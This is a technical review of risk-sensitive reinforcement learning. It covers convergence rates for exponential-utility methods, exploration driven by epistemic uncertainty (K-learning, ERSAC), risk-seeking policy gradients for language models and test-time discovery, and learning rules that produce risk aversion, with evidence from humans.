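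*Finite-Time Analysis of Discounted Exponential-Utility Reinforcement Learning* (Naskar, Vivek and colleagues, 2026) extends the rate to continuous streams of experience. For both algorithms, the error shrinks like 1/√n in the number of updates n, apart from logarithmic factors, so halving the error takes about four times as many updates, whatever the value of β.

This is compatible with the exponential lower bounds because β affects the constant in front of 1/√n. If every stored x is wrong by a factor c, one exact update leaves it wrong by a factor c^γ. With γ = 0.9, values that are 100 times too small become 63 times too small. The error shrinks by 10% on a logarithmic scale, but only from 99% to 98.4% as a fraction of the correct value. The algorithm adds small corrections to x itself, so the proof has to use this fractional error.

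For rewards between −1 and 1 and γ = 0.9, the guaranteed shrinkage factor per exact update is 0.965 at β = −0.1, but at β = −1 it is below 1 by only about 1.3 × 10⁻⁸. One version of the theorem uses step sizes of a/(n + 1), where a would have to exceed about 38 million at β = −1. Naskar and colleagues avoid this requirement by shrinking the step sizes more slowly and averaging all the values of x over time. Their version assumes that each state has a unique best action, and its constants still contain the ratio of the largest to the smallest possible x, which is e^20, or about 490 million, at β = −1.

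The algorithms can again do far better in practice than the theory guarantees. Naskar and colleagues tested both on a slippery cliff grid with a penalty of 1 for each step and 30 for a fall. After 500 episodes with β ≈ −11, both favoured routes away from the edge, and the one-timescale algorithm varied less across the ten runs. The corresponding ratio in the theory is about e^6,700. The experiment shows that the algorithms can learn cautious behaviour, but because the best route depends on β, it doesn't show whether caution makes learning faster or slower.

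### Gradient iterations and the smoothness argument

Policy-gradient researchers often count iterations until the gradient is shorter than some threshold ε. With an exact gradient g and a bound L on the objective's curvature, a step of size 1/L improves the objective by at least ‖g‖²/(2L). If the initial policy is δ₀ below the optimum, the total improvement cannot exceed δ₀, so the gradient must fall below ε within

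2Lδ₀/ε²

steps. A smoother objective, with a smaller L, has a smaller bound.

Liu, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Efficient Risk-Sensitive Policy Gradient*, apply this reasoning to REINFORCE with the objective (1/β)E[exp(βR)]. They obtain the same 1/ε² rate as for risk-neutral REINFORCE. It holds for exact gradients; in their formula, sampling noise can raise the count to the order of 1/ε⁴. They then argue that risk sensitivity multiplies L by

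α = e^u/u, with u = |β| × (sum of discounted absolute rewards),

and that a suitable β makes α less than 1. Their proposed range for |β| runs from (1 − γ)/r_max, where r_max is the largest reward, to about 0.61.

This argument fails because e^u is greater than u for every u. α is smallest at u = 1, where it equals e, about 2.7. The paper gives this minimum as β²e, but substituting u = 1 into the formula gives e. Taken at face value, the analysis makes the risk-sensitive bound on L at least about 2.7 times the risk-neutral one.

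A corrected argument might still favour risk-averse agents. When β is negative and rewards are nonnegative, the weight on an action has size e^(−u)/|β| rather than e^u/|β|, where u is now |β| times the return that follows the action. This size is smaller than the return once u exceeds 0.57, so L could be smaller.

A smaller L would not by itself mean faster progress on the original task. Dividing every reward by 10 divides L, δ₀ and the gradient by 10. The bound therefore falls by a factor of 100, yet an agent trained on the original rewards with a step size 10 times smaller would pass through exactly the same policies. The agent with the smaller rewards meets the threshold sooner only because its gradient at each policy is 10 times smaller.

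The problem is starker in a success-or-failure task. For the one-parameter logistic policy at a 1% success rate, the gradient of the plain exponential objective at β = −4 is 0.0024, while the risk-neutral gradient is 0.0099. With ε = 0.005, the risk-averse agent counts as converged before its first update, while the risk-neutral agent has to reach a 99.5% success rate. Because a small gradient can mean either that the agent has solved the task or that it has barely begun, a fair comparison should count the iterations needed to reach a given untransformed return.

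### Learning curves on CartPole, navigation and MiniGrid

Liu and colleagues report ordinary returns in their experiments. They trained REINFORCE with the Adam optimiser and ten episodes per update. On CartPole, over ten runs, the agent with β = −0.1 learned faster than the risk-neutral agent and reached higher returns, while β = −0.01 mainly made the learning curve steadier. In a second task, where a simulated robot had to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle, training with β = −0.5 or β = −1 was faster and steadier than risk-neutral training, but β = −5 needed more episodes.

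The third task was MiniGrid, a small grid world where the agent starts at a random position and receives a reward only when it reaches the goal. Training lasted 8,000 episodes. At β = −0.1 and β = −0.5, the gradient shrank sooner than in the risk-neutral case, and the returns varied less and had fewer extreme dips. At β = −10, the gradient became large and the learning curve oscillated. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the acceleration in returns was "not pronounced", so the result is better evidence for steadier than for faster learning.

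The gradient comparison is hard to interpret because each β puts the objective on a different scale. MiniGrid rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the weights range in magnitude from 9 to 10 at β = −0.1 but never exceed 0.1 at β = −10. The weights alone would make the gradient smallest at β = −10, the opposite of what happened. Adam may explain this, though the experiment did not test it. At β = −10, a successful episode has almost no weight, so once the agent usually succeeds, its updates come in bursts after occasional failures. Adam would enlarge these bursts because it divides each gradient by the typical size of recent ones.

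All these runs used a learning rate of 0.001. A transformation that happened to suit this rate would look faster even if a risk-neutral agent could match it with another rate. Noorani and colleagues tuned the learning rate in their CartPole comparison, so their finding that agents with either sign of β converged faster than the risk-neutral agent is less open to this problem.

The worst-case sample bounds would suggest the reverse, since they grow with |β| whether β is positive or negative. But CartPole's physics is deterministic, so it cannot produce the rare random outcomes on which those bounds depend. The result is evidence that exponential utility can speed up learning on one simple task, but it gives little reason to expect the same where rare failures dominate the objective.

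## Risk-seeking and risk-averse objectives as drivers of exploration

How fast an agent learns also depends on which samples it collects. Exploration means trying actions whose values are still uncertain, usually giving up some immediate reward, so that the agent can choose better later. The risk parameter can affect exploration by making the agent favor or avoid these uncertain actions. It can also change the updates, which may concentrate the policy on a mediocre action before the agent has learned much about a better one.

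### Chance and ignorance

O'Donoghue (2018), in *Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Regret Bounds*, uses a biased coin to distinguish epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. Someone who keeps flipping the coin learns the probability of heads more precisely, which reduces their epistemic uncertainty, the kind that comes from ignorance. The next flip is still random however much they learn, and this uncertainty due to chance is aleatoric.

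Suppose a familiar action always pays 4, and a new one pays either 10 or 0 with equal probability. If the new action's payoff is random on every try, an agent with β = −0.1 values each try at 3.80 and takes the 4. This choice reflects a preference that more experience gives the agent no reason to change. Now suppose the new action always pays the same amount, but the agent doesn't know whether that amount is 10 or 0 and considers them equally likely. A single try would settle the question. An agent that applies the same formula to its beliefs again gets 3.80 and never tries the action. If the action pays 10, as it does half the time, the agent misses out on 6 points per round forever.

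An agent that plans ahead can avoid this mistake. Over 100 rounds, trying the action once leads to a total of either 1,000 or 396, compared with 400 for never trying it. At β = −0.1 the certainty equivalent of trying is about 402.9, so even a risk-averse agent should try the action. At β = −1 it is 396.7, and the agent should not, because the possible loss of 4 outweighs any possible gain, however large. The best choice changes at β ≈ −0.17. *Epistemic Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2019), which applies utility functions to uncertainty about the environment, likewise notes that the best policy must account for the information an action is expected to provide. *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) plans over beliefs while maximising CVaR, which makes the agent averse both to randomness in outcomes and to its own uncertainty about the environment. Planning over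 beliefs takes far too much computation for most tasks, so practical algorithms need a simpler way to encourage agents to try actions they know little about.

### Exponential utility over beliefs

O'Donoghue's algorithm, K-learning, makes the agent risk-seeking about its ignorance only. If the agent's belief about an action's average reward is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance v, the certainty equivalent is μ + βv/2. With positive β, the less the agent knows about an action, the more it values it. (The paper writes τ for 1/β.)

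At the start of each episode the agent updates its beliefs and adds a bonus to the average reward of every action in every state. For an action that it has tried n times, with k steps left in the episode, the bonus is

β(σ² + k²)/(2(n + 1)),

where σ measures how uncertain the rewards are and k² allows for ignorance about where the action leads. The agent then works backwards from the last step to compute a value K(s,a) for each action, and picks actions with probability proportional to exp(βK(s,a)). Because the bonuses feed into the values of earlier states, the agent will cross familiar ground to reach a part of the task that it knows little about. Adding random noise to individual actions does not produce this.

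Exponential utility makes this backward calculation possible, as it does in planning with a known model. The resulting K-values are optimistic, meaning they are never below the expected value of the best policy under the agent's beliefs.

β rises during training, roughly in proportion to the square root of the number of episodes. In a one-step task with ten actions and σ = 1, O'Donoghue's schedule gives β ≈ 4 at episode 100 and β ≈ 30 at episode 10,000. The agent nevertheless becomes less adventurous about familiar actions. (In a one-step task, k is zero.) An action tried 10 times by episode 100 has a bonus of 0.18, while one tried 1,000 times by episode 10,000 has a bonus of 0.015. As the bonuses fade, the agent's ranking of actions approaches the risk-neutral one. Exponential utility over beliefs therefore changes the path of learning and leaves the goal alone, which exponential utility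 over returns generally does not.

With S states, A actions and H steps per episode, K-learning's regret over T steps, averaged over the agent's prior beliefs, is at most of the order H^(3/2) × √(SAT), ignoring logarithmic factors. This is within a factor of H of the best possible. This bound lacks the exponential factor found by Fei and colleagues because it applies to regret in ordinary returns. The agent uses β to decide what to try, and never has to estimate the certainty equivalent of a return that depends on a very rare outcome.

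### From K-learning to deep networks

K-learning needs a model of the task and a table of states. O'Donoghue (2023), in *Efficient Exploration via Epistemic-Risk-Seeking Policy Optimization*, turns it into a policy-gradient method by setting up a game. One player adjusts the policy to maximise reward plus the ignorance bonus plus (1/β) times the policy's entropy. The other adjusts β to make that total as small as possible. For a single decision with uncertainty σ and policy entropy h, the second player minimises

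βσ²/2 + h/β,

which gives β = √(2h)/σ and a total of σ√(2h). As σ shrinks, β grows but the total optimism disappears. The exact solution of the game comes with a regret bound. The practical algorithm, called ERSAC, instead takes small gradient steps for both players at once, and O'Donoghue knows of no such guarantee for it.

The main test was DeepSea, a square grid in which the agent moves down one row per step and must choose "right" every time to reach the reward in the far corner. An agent acting at random reaches the corner about once in 16,000 episodes at depth 14 and about once in 10^30 at depth 100. Within 100,000 episodes, an ordinary actor-critic could not solve grids deeper than about 14. Adding a bonus proportional to the standard deviation of the reward predictions raised this limit to about 50. Bootstrapped DQN, which trains several value networks and explores by following their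 differing estimates, had about the same limit. ERSAC solved depth 100, and the number of episodes it needed grew with the square of the depth.

On 57 Atari games, a version of O'Donoghue's agent that also learned from stored experience reached the peak median score of a comparable actor-critic in about 1.8 times fewer frames. The gain is more convincing because O'Donoghue had tuned the shared settings for the actor-critic. It is much smaller than the gain on DeepSea, a task designed to make random exploration fail.

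### Bold about ignorance, cautious about chance

An agent can hold opposite attitudes to the two kinds of uncertainty. Suppose it values an action at

mean + (β_c/2) × chance variance + (β_i/2) × ignorance variance,

with β_c = −0.1 for chance and β_i = +0.1 for ignorance. An action with an average payoff of 6 and a chance variance of 25 competes with a sure 5. After n tries the variance of the agent's estimate of the average is about 25/n, so the action is worth 6 − 1.25 + 1.25/n. The agent keeps choosing it for about five tries and then settles on the sure 5, as its caution about chance requires. With β_i = −0.1 it would have stopped after the first.

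The algorithms of Fei and colleagues add a bonus for rarely tried actions, even when the agent is risk-averse. The bonus makes the agent optimistic about what it doesn't know, while its objective remains averse to randomness in outcomes.

The difficulty in deep reinforcement learning is distinguishing randomness in the environment from the agent's own lack of knowledge. If an agent mistakes the first for the second, its exploration bonus never shrinks and it keeps returning to whatever is noisiest. If it avoids all variation, it won't find out which parts of the task are dangerous and which are merely unfamiliar. *OVD-Explorer* (2023) describes both failures in continuous control, and combines optimism about the possible return with avoidance of areas where the noise is high. Other methods estimate the two uncertainties separately and add them. According to Malekzadeh, Hou and Plataniotis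 (2024), in *A unified uncertainty-aware exploration*, this sum leads to excessive risk-taking and unstable training. They instead have the agent learn a distribution of returns whose own parameters are uncertain, so a single model represents both uncertainties.

Avoiding poorly understood actions does make sense when the agent cannot experiment. *Model-Based Epistemic Variance of Values for Risk-Aware Policy Optimization* (2023) uses one objective that can be set to favor uncertainty due to limited data, for exploration, or to penalize it, for learning from a fixed dataset. With a fixed dataset, the agent cannot correct a wrong guess about an untried action until someone deploys the policy.

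### Why softmax policies linger near a poor solution

Most risk-sensitive policy-gradient agents do not model their epistemic uncertainty. They explore only through the randomness of the policy, which can fade too early.

A softmax policy has one parameter θ(a) per action and picks a with probability proportional to exp(θ(a)). For a single decision, the policy gradient moves each parameter at the rate

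π(a) × A(a),

the action's probability times its advantage. A very good action that the policy rarely picks therefore gains little, even when the agent knows the gradient exactly. Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, proved that for a single decision the shortfall in expected reward after t updates is at most 1/(c²t), where c is the lowest probability that the best action ever has during training. If c is 0.01, the bound only starts to mean anything after 10,000 updates.

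In one example, three actions have rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. When their initial probabilities were 0.05, 0.01 and 0.94, the policy was close to optimal after 100 updates. When they were 0.01, 0.05 and 0.94, it needed more than 7,000. In the second case the average reward is initially 0.149, so the two good actions have similar advantages, 0.851 and 0.751. But the policy chooses the 0.9 action five times as often as the best one, so that action's parameter rises 4.4 times as fast. The policy soon chooses the 0.9 action almost every time. The best action then has an advantage of at most about 0.1 and is still very unlikely to be chosen, so its parameter rises slowly.

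An entropy bonus speeds up convergence, though to a slightly different optimum. Mei and colleagues also point out that the bonus doesn't depend on the agent's uncertainty. It keeps all actions somewhat likely, including those the agent has tried many times and found to be bad.

Mei and Osband (2026), in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, trace the trap to the bad actions. Near a policy that almost always picks one mediocre favourite, occasional worse actions pull the average reward below the favourite's. This gives the favourite a positive advantage, and because its probability is close to 1, its parameter grows at nearly full speed. Their remedy multiplies each action's contribution by a gate between 0 and 1,

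sigmoid(A(a) × log(1/π(a)) / η),

where η sets how sharp the gate is. Rare actions that turn out well count almost fully, and rare actions that turn out badly count for almost nothing. In the sharpest version, which ignores every negative advantage, they prove that the time to escape grows only with the logarithm of π(favourite)/π(best), provided that the best action has a fair share of the remaining probability. For ordinary policy gradient it can be exponentially long.

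They also tested the gate on a neural network that classified handwritten digits. They first trained the network to give one wrong digit for every image, for up to 10,000 steps, and then trained it with rewards for another 10,000. Averaged over 100 runs per setting, the final error rose with the length of the bad pretraining under ordinary policy gradient but stayed flat under the gated version.

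Ignoring bad outcomes can reduce average reward when different situations share parameters. In Mei and Osband's counterexample, one parameter sets the probability p of taking a risky action in two equally likely situations. The action earns +10 in one and −100 in the other, while declining earns 0. Ordinary policy gradient correctly drives p to zero, but the sharpest gate settles at p = 1/11, which loses 4.1 per episode on average.

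A risk-seeking agent can do worse on the same task. If it takes a separate certainty equivalent for each situation at β = 1, its objective is almost exactly ½(10 + log p) + ½ log(1 − p). This is highest at p = ½, where the agent loses 22.5 per episode. The gated method instead has the highest average reward as its target, and reaches it when every situation has its own parameters.

### Risk-seeking updates in a bandit without risk

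Jiang and colleagues used positive β to escape the same kind of trap. They first tested this on a bandit, a task with a single repeated decision, with 100 actions (arms) and deterministic rewards. The best arm gave a reward of 1.0, and a separate peak in the rewards reached 0.6. They started with a softmax policy concentrated around the 0.6 arm and updated it from 16 samples at a time with a learning rate of 0.1. The policy converged to the 0.6 arm when β was below 4 and reached the best arm when β was 4 or more.

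The best arm is the same at every β, so the difference is entirely an effect on learning. Each arm gives a fixed reward, and the agent does not track its uncertainty about those rewards. The returns vary only because the policy is random, and β determines how the updates respond to that variation.

Three lemmas explain the result for a single update with an exact gradient. A reduced version with three arms illustrates all of them. Let the policy pick an arm worth 0.6 with probability 0.89, an arm worth 0 with probability 0.10 and the best arm, worth 1, with probability 0.01. One update at a learning rate of 0.1 changes the best arm's probability as follows, relative to its current value:

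| β | Change in the best arm's probability |
|---|---|
| −4 | −0.85% |
| 0 | −0.34% |
| 4 | +0.02% |
| 8 | +0.39% |
| 16 | +0.96% |
| 32 | +0.56% |
| 64 | +0.28% |

According to the first lemma, whenever some arm is neither the best nor the worst, there are starting policies from which the ordinary update makes the best arm less likely. The row for β = 0 is an example. The 0.6 arm is slightly better than the average of 0.544, and its probability is so high that its parameter rises about 11 times as fast as the best arm's.

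The second lemma states that from any starting policy, a large enough β makes the best arm more likely. If the best arm has probability p and beats the runner-up by Δ, then E[exp(βR)] is at least p·exp(βR_best). Once β exceeds log(1/p)/Δ, this lower bound is larger than the runner-up's exponential, so every arm except the best has a negative advantage. In the three-arm example this threshold is 11.5, although the runner-up's advantage already turns negative near β = 3.8. That value depends on the starting policy, so its closeness to the experiment's threshold of 4 is a coincidence. The threshold grows only logarithmically in 1/p, so lowering the best arm's probability to one in a million raises it to only about 35.

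The third lemma shows that, beyond some level, raising β makes the improvement smaller again. At large β, the best arm's advantage approaches (1/p − 1)/β and the others approach −1/β, so all of them shrink in proportion to 1/β. Jiang and colleagues saw the same slowdown in the bandit's learning curves. The slowdown is mostly a matter of step size, because at large β a higher learning rate restores the speed without changing the direction of the update.

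The experiments included no negative values of β, but the first row of the table shows what the formula implies for them. At β = −4, the best arm loses ground 2.5 times as fast as at β = 0, because the rare zeros dominate the update, which then favors any arm that avoids them. A risk-averse agent can therefore get stuck on a mediocre action even in a task with no risk.

The lemmas assume that the agent knows the exact gradient. When it relies on samples instead, a high β amplifies the effect of finding a good arm only after the agent has sampled that arm. If the best arm has a probability of one in a million, it turns up only about once in 62,500 batches of 16. Until then, a positive β makes the policy concentrate more slowly on a worse arm. For example, in a batch with 90% of samples worth 0.6 and 10% worth 0, the 0.6 arm has an advantage of 0.06 at β = 0 but only 0.025 at β = 4. K-learning,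 by contrast, would raise the value of an arm because the agent had never tried it.

### Language models and the number of attempts

Jiang and colleagues see the same trap in language models, which begin reinforcement learning already strongly biased toward certain answers by earlier training. Ordinary training often makes a model more likely to solve a problem on its first attempt but reduces the variety of its solutions. The loss of variety is measured with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Pass@1 is therefore ordinary accuracy.

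Their method, RS-GRPO, replaces the advantage in the standard algorithm GRPO with the entropic advantage, computed separately for each problem from 16 sampled answers. With β = 2, the averages over six sets of competition-style mathematics problems were as follows (pass@1 / pass@32, in percent):

| Model | Before training | GRPO | RS-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 6.7 / 30.5 | 21.4 / 37.5 | 21.3 / 42.0 |
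| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 4.9 / 28.7 | 26.6 / 45.3 | 28.6 / 48.3 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 14.8 / 38.4 | 27.7 / 48.1 | 30.3 / 53.1 |

RS-GRPO gains three to five points in pass@32, with little or no loss in pass@1. Methods designed to maximise pass@k had mixed results on pass@32. One by Mahdavi and colleagues scored 42.3% with the smallest model and 51.0% with the 7B model, but its pass@1 was lower than RS-GRPO's on both (20.4% and 26.2%). Another, by Walder and Karkhanis, scored 36.6% on pass@32 with the smallest model, which was lower than GRPO's score.

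With higher values of β, from 0 to 8, the model solved more of the training problems at least once, but its average training reward rose more slowly. Jiang and colleagues connect the slower rise with their third lemma. The reweighting of problems is at least as plausible a cause. When answers are rewarded only as right or wrong, a positive β shifts effort from problems the model solves about half the time, where the average reward is easiest to raise, to problems it rarely solves.

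The changes on individual problems fit this account. RS-GRPO at least occasionally solved 8% of the problems that the GRPO-trained 7B model never solved in 1,024 attempts, while only 3% went from sometimes solved to never solved. It did slightly worse on the easiest problems, failing at least once on 3% of those that GRPO always solved, while 1% improved to a perfect score.

Another comparison used β = 8 and up to 1,024 attempts per problem. Three models trained with GRPO did worse than their untrained versions once k exceeded 256, whereas RS-GRPO did better than the untrained versions. On two other models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, RS-GRPO beat GRPO but not the untrained model at high k. The Llama model did worse after training even at β = 2 and k = 32. Its pass@32 on the 500-problem set MATH500 fell from 89.6% to 78.4% with GRPO and to 83.8% with RS-GRPO.

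Jiang and colleagues suspect that in these cases the best policy is too far from the starting one. Their training procedure supports this explanation. It discards any problem on which all 16 answers fail, so the model learns nothing, whatever the value of β, from problems it practically never solves.

Starting with a high β and lowering it, switching to ordinary training partway, and using a higher β on harder problems each failed to beat a constant β = 2 on pass@1. The entropy of the model's outputs was lowest at β = 0 but did not rise steadily with β, so it is a poor measure of how much a risk-seeking model explores.

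In these experiments, unlike in the bandit, β can change both how a model learns and, if the model can't solve every problem, which policy is best for it. The gains in pass@k could come from either effect.

### Training for the best attempt

In some applications only the best attempt matters, and a risk-seeking objective is then close to the real goal. Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, train a language model on a single open problem, such as finding a faster program or a tighter mathematical bound. Their system, TTT-Discover, keeps the best solution found and has no further use for the policy. The model repeatedly picks an earlier solution s as a starting point and tries to improve it, and training maximises the average over starting points of

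log E[exp(β(s)R)].

This is β(s) times the entropic risk measure, with a separate risk parameter for each starting point. Leaving out the factor 1/β makes the advantage of a single best attempt approach 1/p − 1 at large β, where p is the attempt's probability, instead of shrinking towards zero. This avoids the slowdown in the third lemma of Jiang and colleagues.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues found it hard to choose one constant β that worked across tasks. Too large a value made early training unstable, and too small a value made the advantages vanish later, when improvements became tiny. If the best attempt beats a typical one by 0.1, β = 10 gives it 2.7 times the weight. When the gap shrinks to 0.001, the same β gives it only 1% more weight, and restoring the original weighting would take β = 1,000. They therefore set β(s) by limiting the relative entropy between the reweighted distribution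 of attempts and the original one. If all the gaps between rewards shrink tenfold, this rule raises β tenfold and leaves the weights unchanged.

TTT-Discover set several records in January 2026 using an openly available model and about $500 of computing per problem. It lowered the best upper bound in Erdős's minimum overlap problem from 0.380924 to 0.380876, and wrote a program for one type of graphics processor that ran in 1,161 microseconds, compared with 1,371 for the best human entry. It also used a search rule that balanced promising starting points against neglected ones, so these records cannot be attributed to the objective alone.

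The search rule addresses a weakness of the objective. *CURIO* (2026), which builds on the same formula, warns that a larger β may reduce exploration of directions that score poorly now but could produce better results later. Exponential weights favour attempts that already score well, which unfinished new ideas usually don't. *CURIO* therefore adds a curiosity bonus for attempts whose effects on the model's internal state are hard to predict.

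Riaz, Umer and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery*, measured the problem on four of the mathematical tasks, using a smaller model and short runs of six rounds. They sorted the correct solutions into families of algorithms and tracked the entropy of the mix. Under TTT-Discover, entropy fell to 0.65 bits by the fifth round, equivalent to about 1.6 equally common families. Their own version trains five variants of the model side by side and gives a bonus to attempts on which the variants' predictions of the next word differ, a sign of uncertainty due to lack of knowledge rather than chance. The bonus grows with β(s), so it is strongest when the objective is most selective. This version kept entropy at about 1.42 bits, equivalent to 2.7 equally common families, and its best solution was better than TTT-Discover's on three of the four tasks.

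Riaz and colleagues attribute the loss of variety to training for expected reward. But TTT-Discover, the method they compare against, already maximises the entropic objective with positive β. Their result is therefore better evidence that a risk-seeking objective does not keep an agent exploring, and that a separate bonus for epistemic uncertainty can.

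## Learning rules that produce risk aversion by themselves

An agent trained only to maximize average reward can still become risk-averse because of how it learns. It may come to prefer a certain reward to a gamble with a higher average reward if it adjusts its estimates more when rewards are lower than expected than when they are higher, or if it stops trying an option after a run of bad luck.

### Unequal steps for good and bad surprises

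*Risk Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Neuneier and Mihatsch, 1998) transforms the agent's prediction error, called the temporal-difference error δ, instead of the rewards. The rule multiplies δ by 1 − κ when it is positive and by 1 + κ when it is negative, with κ between −1 and 1. The agent then moves its estimate V by the step size η times the result. A positive κ gives negative errors more weight than positive ones.

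For the even gamble between 10 and 0, the estimate stops drifting when the upward and downward pulls balance:

½(1 − κ)(10 − V) = ½(1 + κ)V.

The solution is V = 5(1 − κ), which is 4 at κ = 0.2. An agent with exponential utility and β ≈ −0.082 puts the same value on this gamble. If the payoffs double to 20 or 0, the κ agent's value also doubles, to 8, but the exponential agent's rises only to 6.28. Unlike β, κ does not depend on the units of reward.

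The parameter also changes how fast the agent learns. If the 10 has probability p, the average update is

η × (1 + κ(1 − 2p)) × (V* − V),

where V* is the value at which learning settles. At p = 0.9 and κ = 0.2 the middle factor is 0.84, so the agent approaches V* = 8.57 more slowly than a neutral learner approaches the mean of 9. At p = 0.1 the factor is 1.16. The agent is therefore slow to learn about options that usually pay off and quick to learn about those that usually don't. A single parameter moves both the end point and the pace, and only at p = ½ does the pace stay the same.

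The formula applies while V lies between the two outcomes. When the payment is certain, the errors all have the same sign and V settles at the correct amount for every κ, so κ changes only the speed of learning. With η = 0.1, κ = 0.9 and a true payment of 10, an estimate that starts at 0 takes 230 updates to reach 9, compared with 22 for a neutral learner. If the payment then drops to 0, the estimate falls below 1 in 11 updates.

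### Utility functions applied to prediction errors

Shen, Tobia and colleagues (2014), in *Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, generalised the rule to other increasing functions u. Their version of Q-learning moves each value by η(u(δ) − x₀), where x₀ is a reference level. For a single decision with random reward R, the value settles at the number m that satisfies

E[u(R − m)] = x₀.

If u(δ) = (exp(βδ) − 1)/β and x₀ = 0, this condition becomes E[exp(β(R − m))] = 1, so m is exactly the entropic risk measure. Over several steps, the agent applies u at every transition, which gives a form of the nested criterion.

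Shen and colleagues prove that the values converge if the slope of u stays between two positive bounds, the step sizes shrink suitably and the agent keeps trying every action in every state. The exponential violates the slope condition, so they truncate it for large errors. Suppose it is not truncated, β = −1, η = 0.1 and the agent values an action at 10 when its reward drops permanently to 0. The first update lowers the value by about 2,200. Each later update raises it by at most 0.1, so recovery takes about 22,000 updates.

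### Evidence from people

Niv, Edlund and colleagues (2012), in *Neural prediction errors reveal a risk-sensitive reinforcement-learning process in the human brain*, looked for this kind of learning in brain scans. *Is Model Fitting Necessary for Model-Based fMRI?* describes their experiment. Sixteen people learned by experience how much five symbols paid. Two paid nothing, one paid 20¢, one paid 40¢, and one paid 0¢ or 40¢ with equal chance. On some trials they chose between two symbols. On others they had to pick the only symbol shown, so they kept sampling every option, including those they disliked.

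Beggs (2021) reports in *Reference Points and Learning* that a model with unequal steps for positive and negative errors fitted these data better than either ordinary learning or a model that applied a utility function to the payoffs. Niv and colleagues found that the brain's evaluation of the risky symbol fluctuated with people's reluctance to choose it.

Shen and colleagues used a longer task, in which thirty people played 80 rounds of three investment decisions. They staked 0 to 3 euros each time, and their stakes determined which market they faced next. The path reached by bold investment earned 90 per round on average, while consistently cautious investment lost 9.75. Seventeen people mostly followed the best path, six mostly followed the losing one, and seven had no clear preference.

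The researchers compared models by the Bayesian information criterion, which measures fit with a penalty for extra parameters. Relative to ordinary Q-learning, transforming the prediction errors improved the score by 500 points, while transforming the rewards improved it by only 23. Action values from the model with transformed prediction errors also correlated with activity in several brain regions, including the striatum and the insula. Action values from ordinary Q-learning predicted no changes in activity, even at a lenient statistical threshold.

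This is good evidence that people don't learn in proportion to their errors, but weaker evidence about their attitude to risk. For most participants, the best-fitting function flattened out in both directions, so large surprises changed their estimates less than proportionally. The same parameters also set the learning rate, so the function may fit better partly because of how fast the estimates change rather than where they settle.

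Recent prediction errors may also affect risk-taking more directly. In *An association between prediction errors and risk-seeking*, Moeller, Grohn and colleagues (2021) used a theory of learning in the basal ganglia to predict that positive errors would make people more risk-seeking and negative ones more risk-averse. They reported behavioural evidence for this from a bandit task.

### What asymmetric learners come to prefer

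Beggs identified the preferences that these rules produce. With the κ rule, the learned value is an expectile, the number that minimises average squared error when overestimates are weighted more heavily than underestimates (1.5 times as heavily at κ = 0.2). An agent that ranks gambles by their expectiles has a simple form of disappointment aversion, a theory that Faruk Gul proposed in 1991. In longer tasks, the agent's preferences follow a nested criterion. Economists know such preferences from a 1989 paper by Epstein and Zin and usually justify them with axioms. Beggs showed that a simple learner can acquire them without axioms if it keeps experimenting.

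Applying a function u to the errors generally leads to different preferences from applying it to the payoffs. With payoffs, the certainty equivalent is the lowest price at which the agent would sell the gamble. With errors, it is the highest price at which the agent would buy it, because E[u(R − m)] = u(0) means paying m leaves the agent no better or worse off. The two prices are equal for every gamble only when u is exponential.

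### Rules that adjust choice probabilities directly

Some learning rules store no value estimates and change the probability of each action directly, as policy-gradient algorithms do through the policy's parameters. In *Learning and Risk Aversion*, Oyarzun and Sarin (2011) asked which of these rules are risk-averse in every environment, meaning that the probability of choosing one of the safest actions never falls on average from one round to the next. An action is among the safest if every risk-averse expected-utility maximiser would consider it at least as good as any other.

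A learning rule provably qualifies exactly when it meets two conditions. First, if all actions have the same payoff distribution, the choice probabilities must stay the same on average. Second, the new probability of each action the agent did not choose must be a convex function of the payoff the agent received.

John Cross's 1973 rule changes the probability of choosing each action in proportion to the payoff, which makes it risk-neutral. Roth and Erev's 1995 rule is risk-averse, even though it doesn't transform payoffs. The agent adds each payoff to a running total for the chosen action and picks actions with probabilities proportional to their totals. An unchosen action's new probability is its total divided by the new sum of all totals. This is convex in the payoff, so for the same average payoff, more variability raises the unchosen actions' expected probabilities and lowers the chosen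 action's.

Suppose a sure 5 and a gamble with the same mean, paying 10 or 0, both start with totals of 10. The learner chooses the sure 5 with a probability of 50% in the first round and, on average, 50.8% in the second. With starting totals of 100, the average rises only to 50.01%, so the bias towards the sure option weakens as experience accumulates.

In a third rule, from March (1996), a payoff x from the chosen action multiplies the probability of every other action by (1 − λ)^x. The parameter λ acts as a learning rate, and Oyarzun and Sarin show that it also sets the risk attitude. If the agent takes only a small enough fraction θ of each prescribed step, it almost certainly ends up with the action that maximises exponential utility at β = log(1 − λ). Offered the gamble or a sure 4, it should settle on the gamble at λ = 0.05 (β ≈ −0.051) and on the 4 at λ = 0.1 (β ≈ −0.105). Lowering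 either θ or λ slows learning, but only lowering λ also makes the agent less risk-averse.

Agents that choose according to average past payoffs generally fail the first of the two conditions, so they do not count as risk-averse under the theorem. They can still become cautious because of the data they collect.

### The hot stove effect

Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, argued that people and organisations can look risk-averse just because they repeat what has worked. They called this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat that burns itself once and then avoids cold stoves as well. Denrell explains the mechanism in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*. A learner that overestimates an option keeps choosing it and discovers the error, but a learner that underestimates it stays away and so doesn't discover the error. He extends the argument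 to learners that sample a disliked option less often instead of avoiding it completely.

Suppose an agent knows that one option always pays 4, and it tries a second option once, a gamble that pays 10 or 0 with equal probability. It then always picks the option with the higher average payoff so far, and gambles if they are tied. Half the time the first payoff is 0, and the agent never gambles again. If the first payoff is 10, it keeps gambling, but an unlucky run can still pull the average below 4 and make it stop. In total, 75% of such agents eventually settle on the sure 4 forever, although the gamble has a mean of 5 and their objective is risk-neutral.

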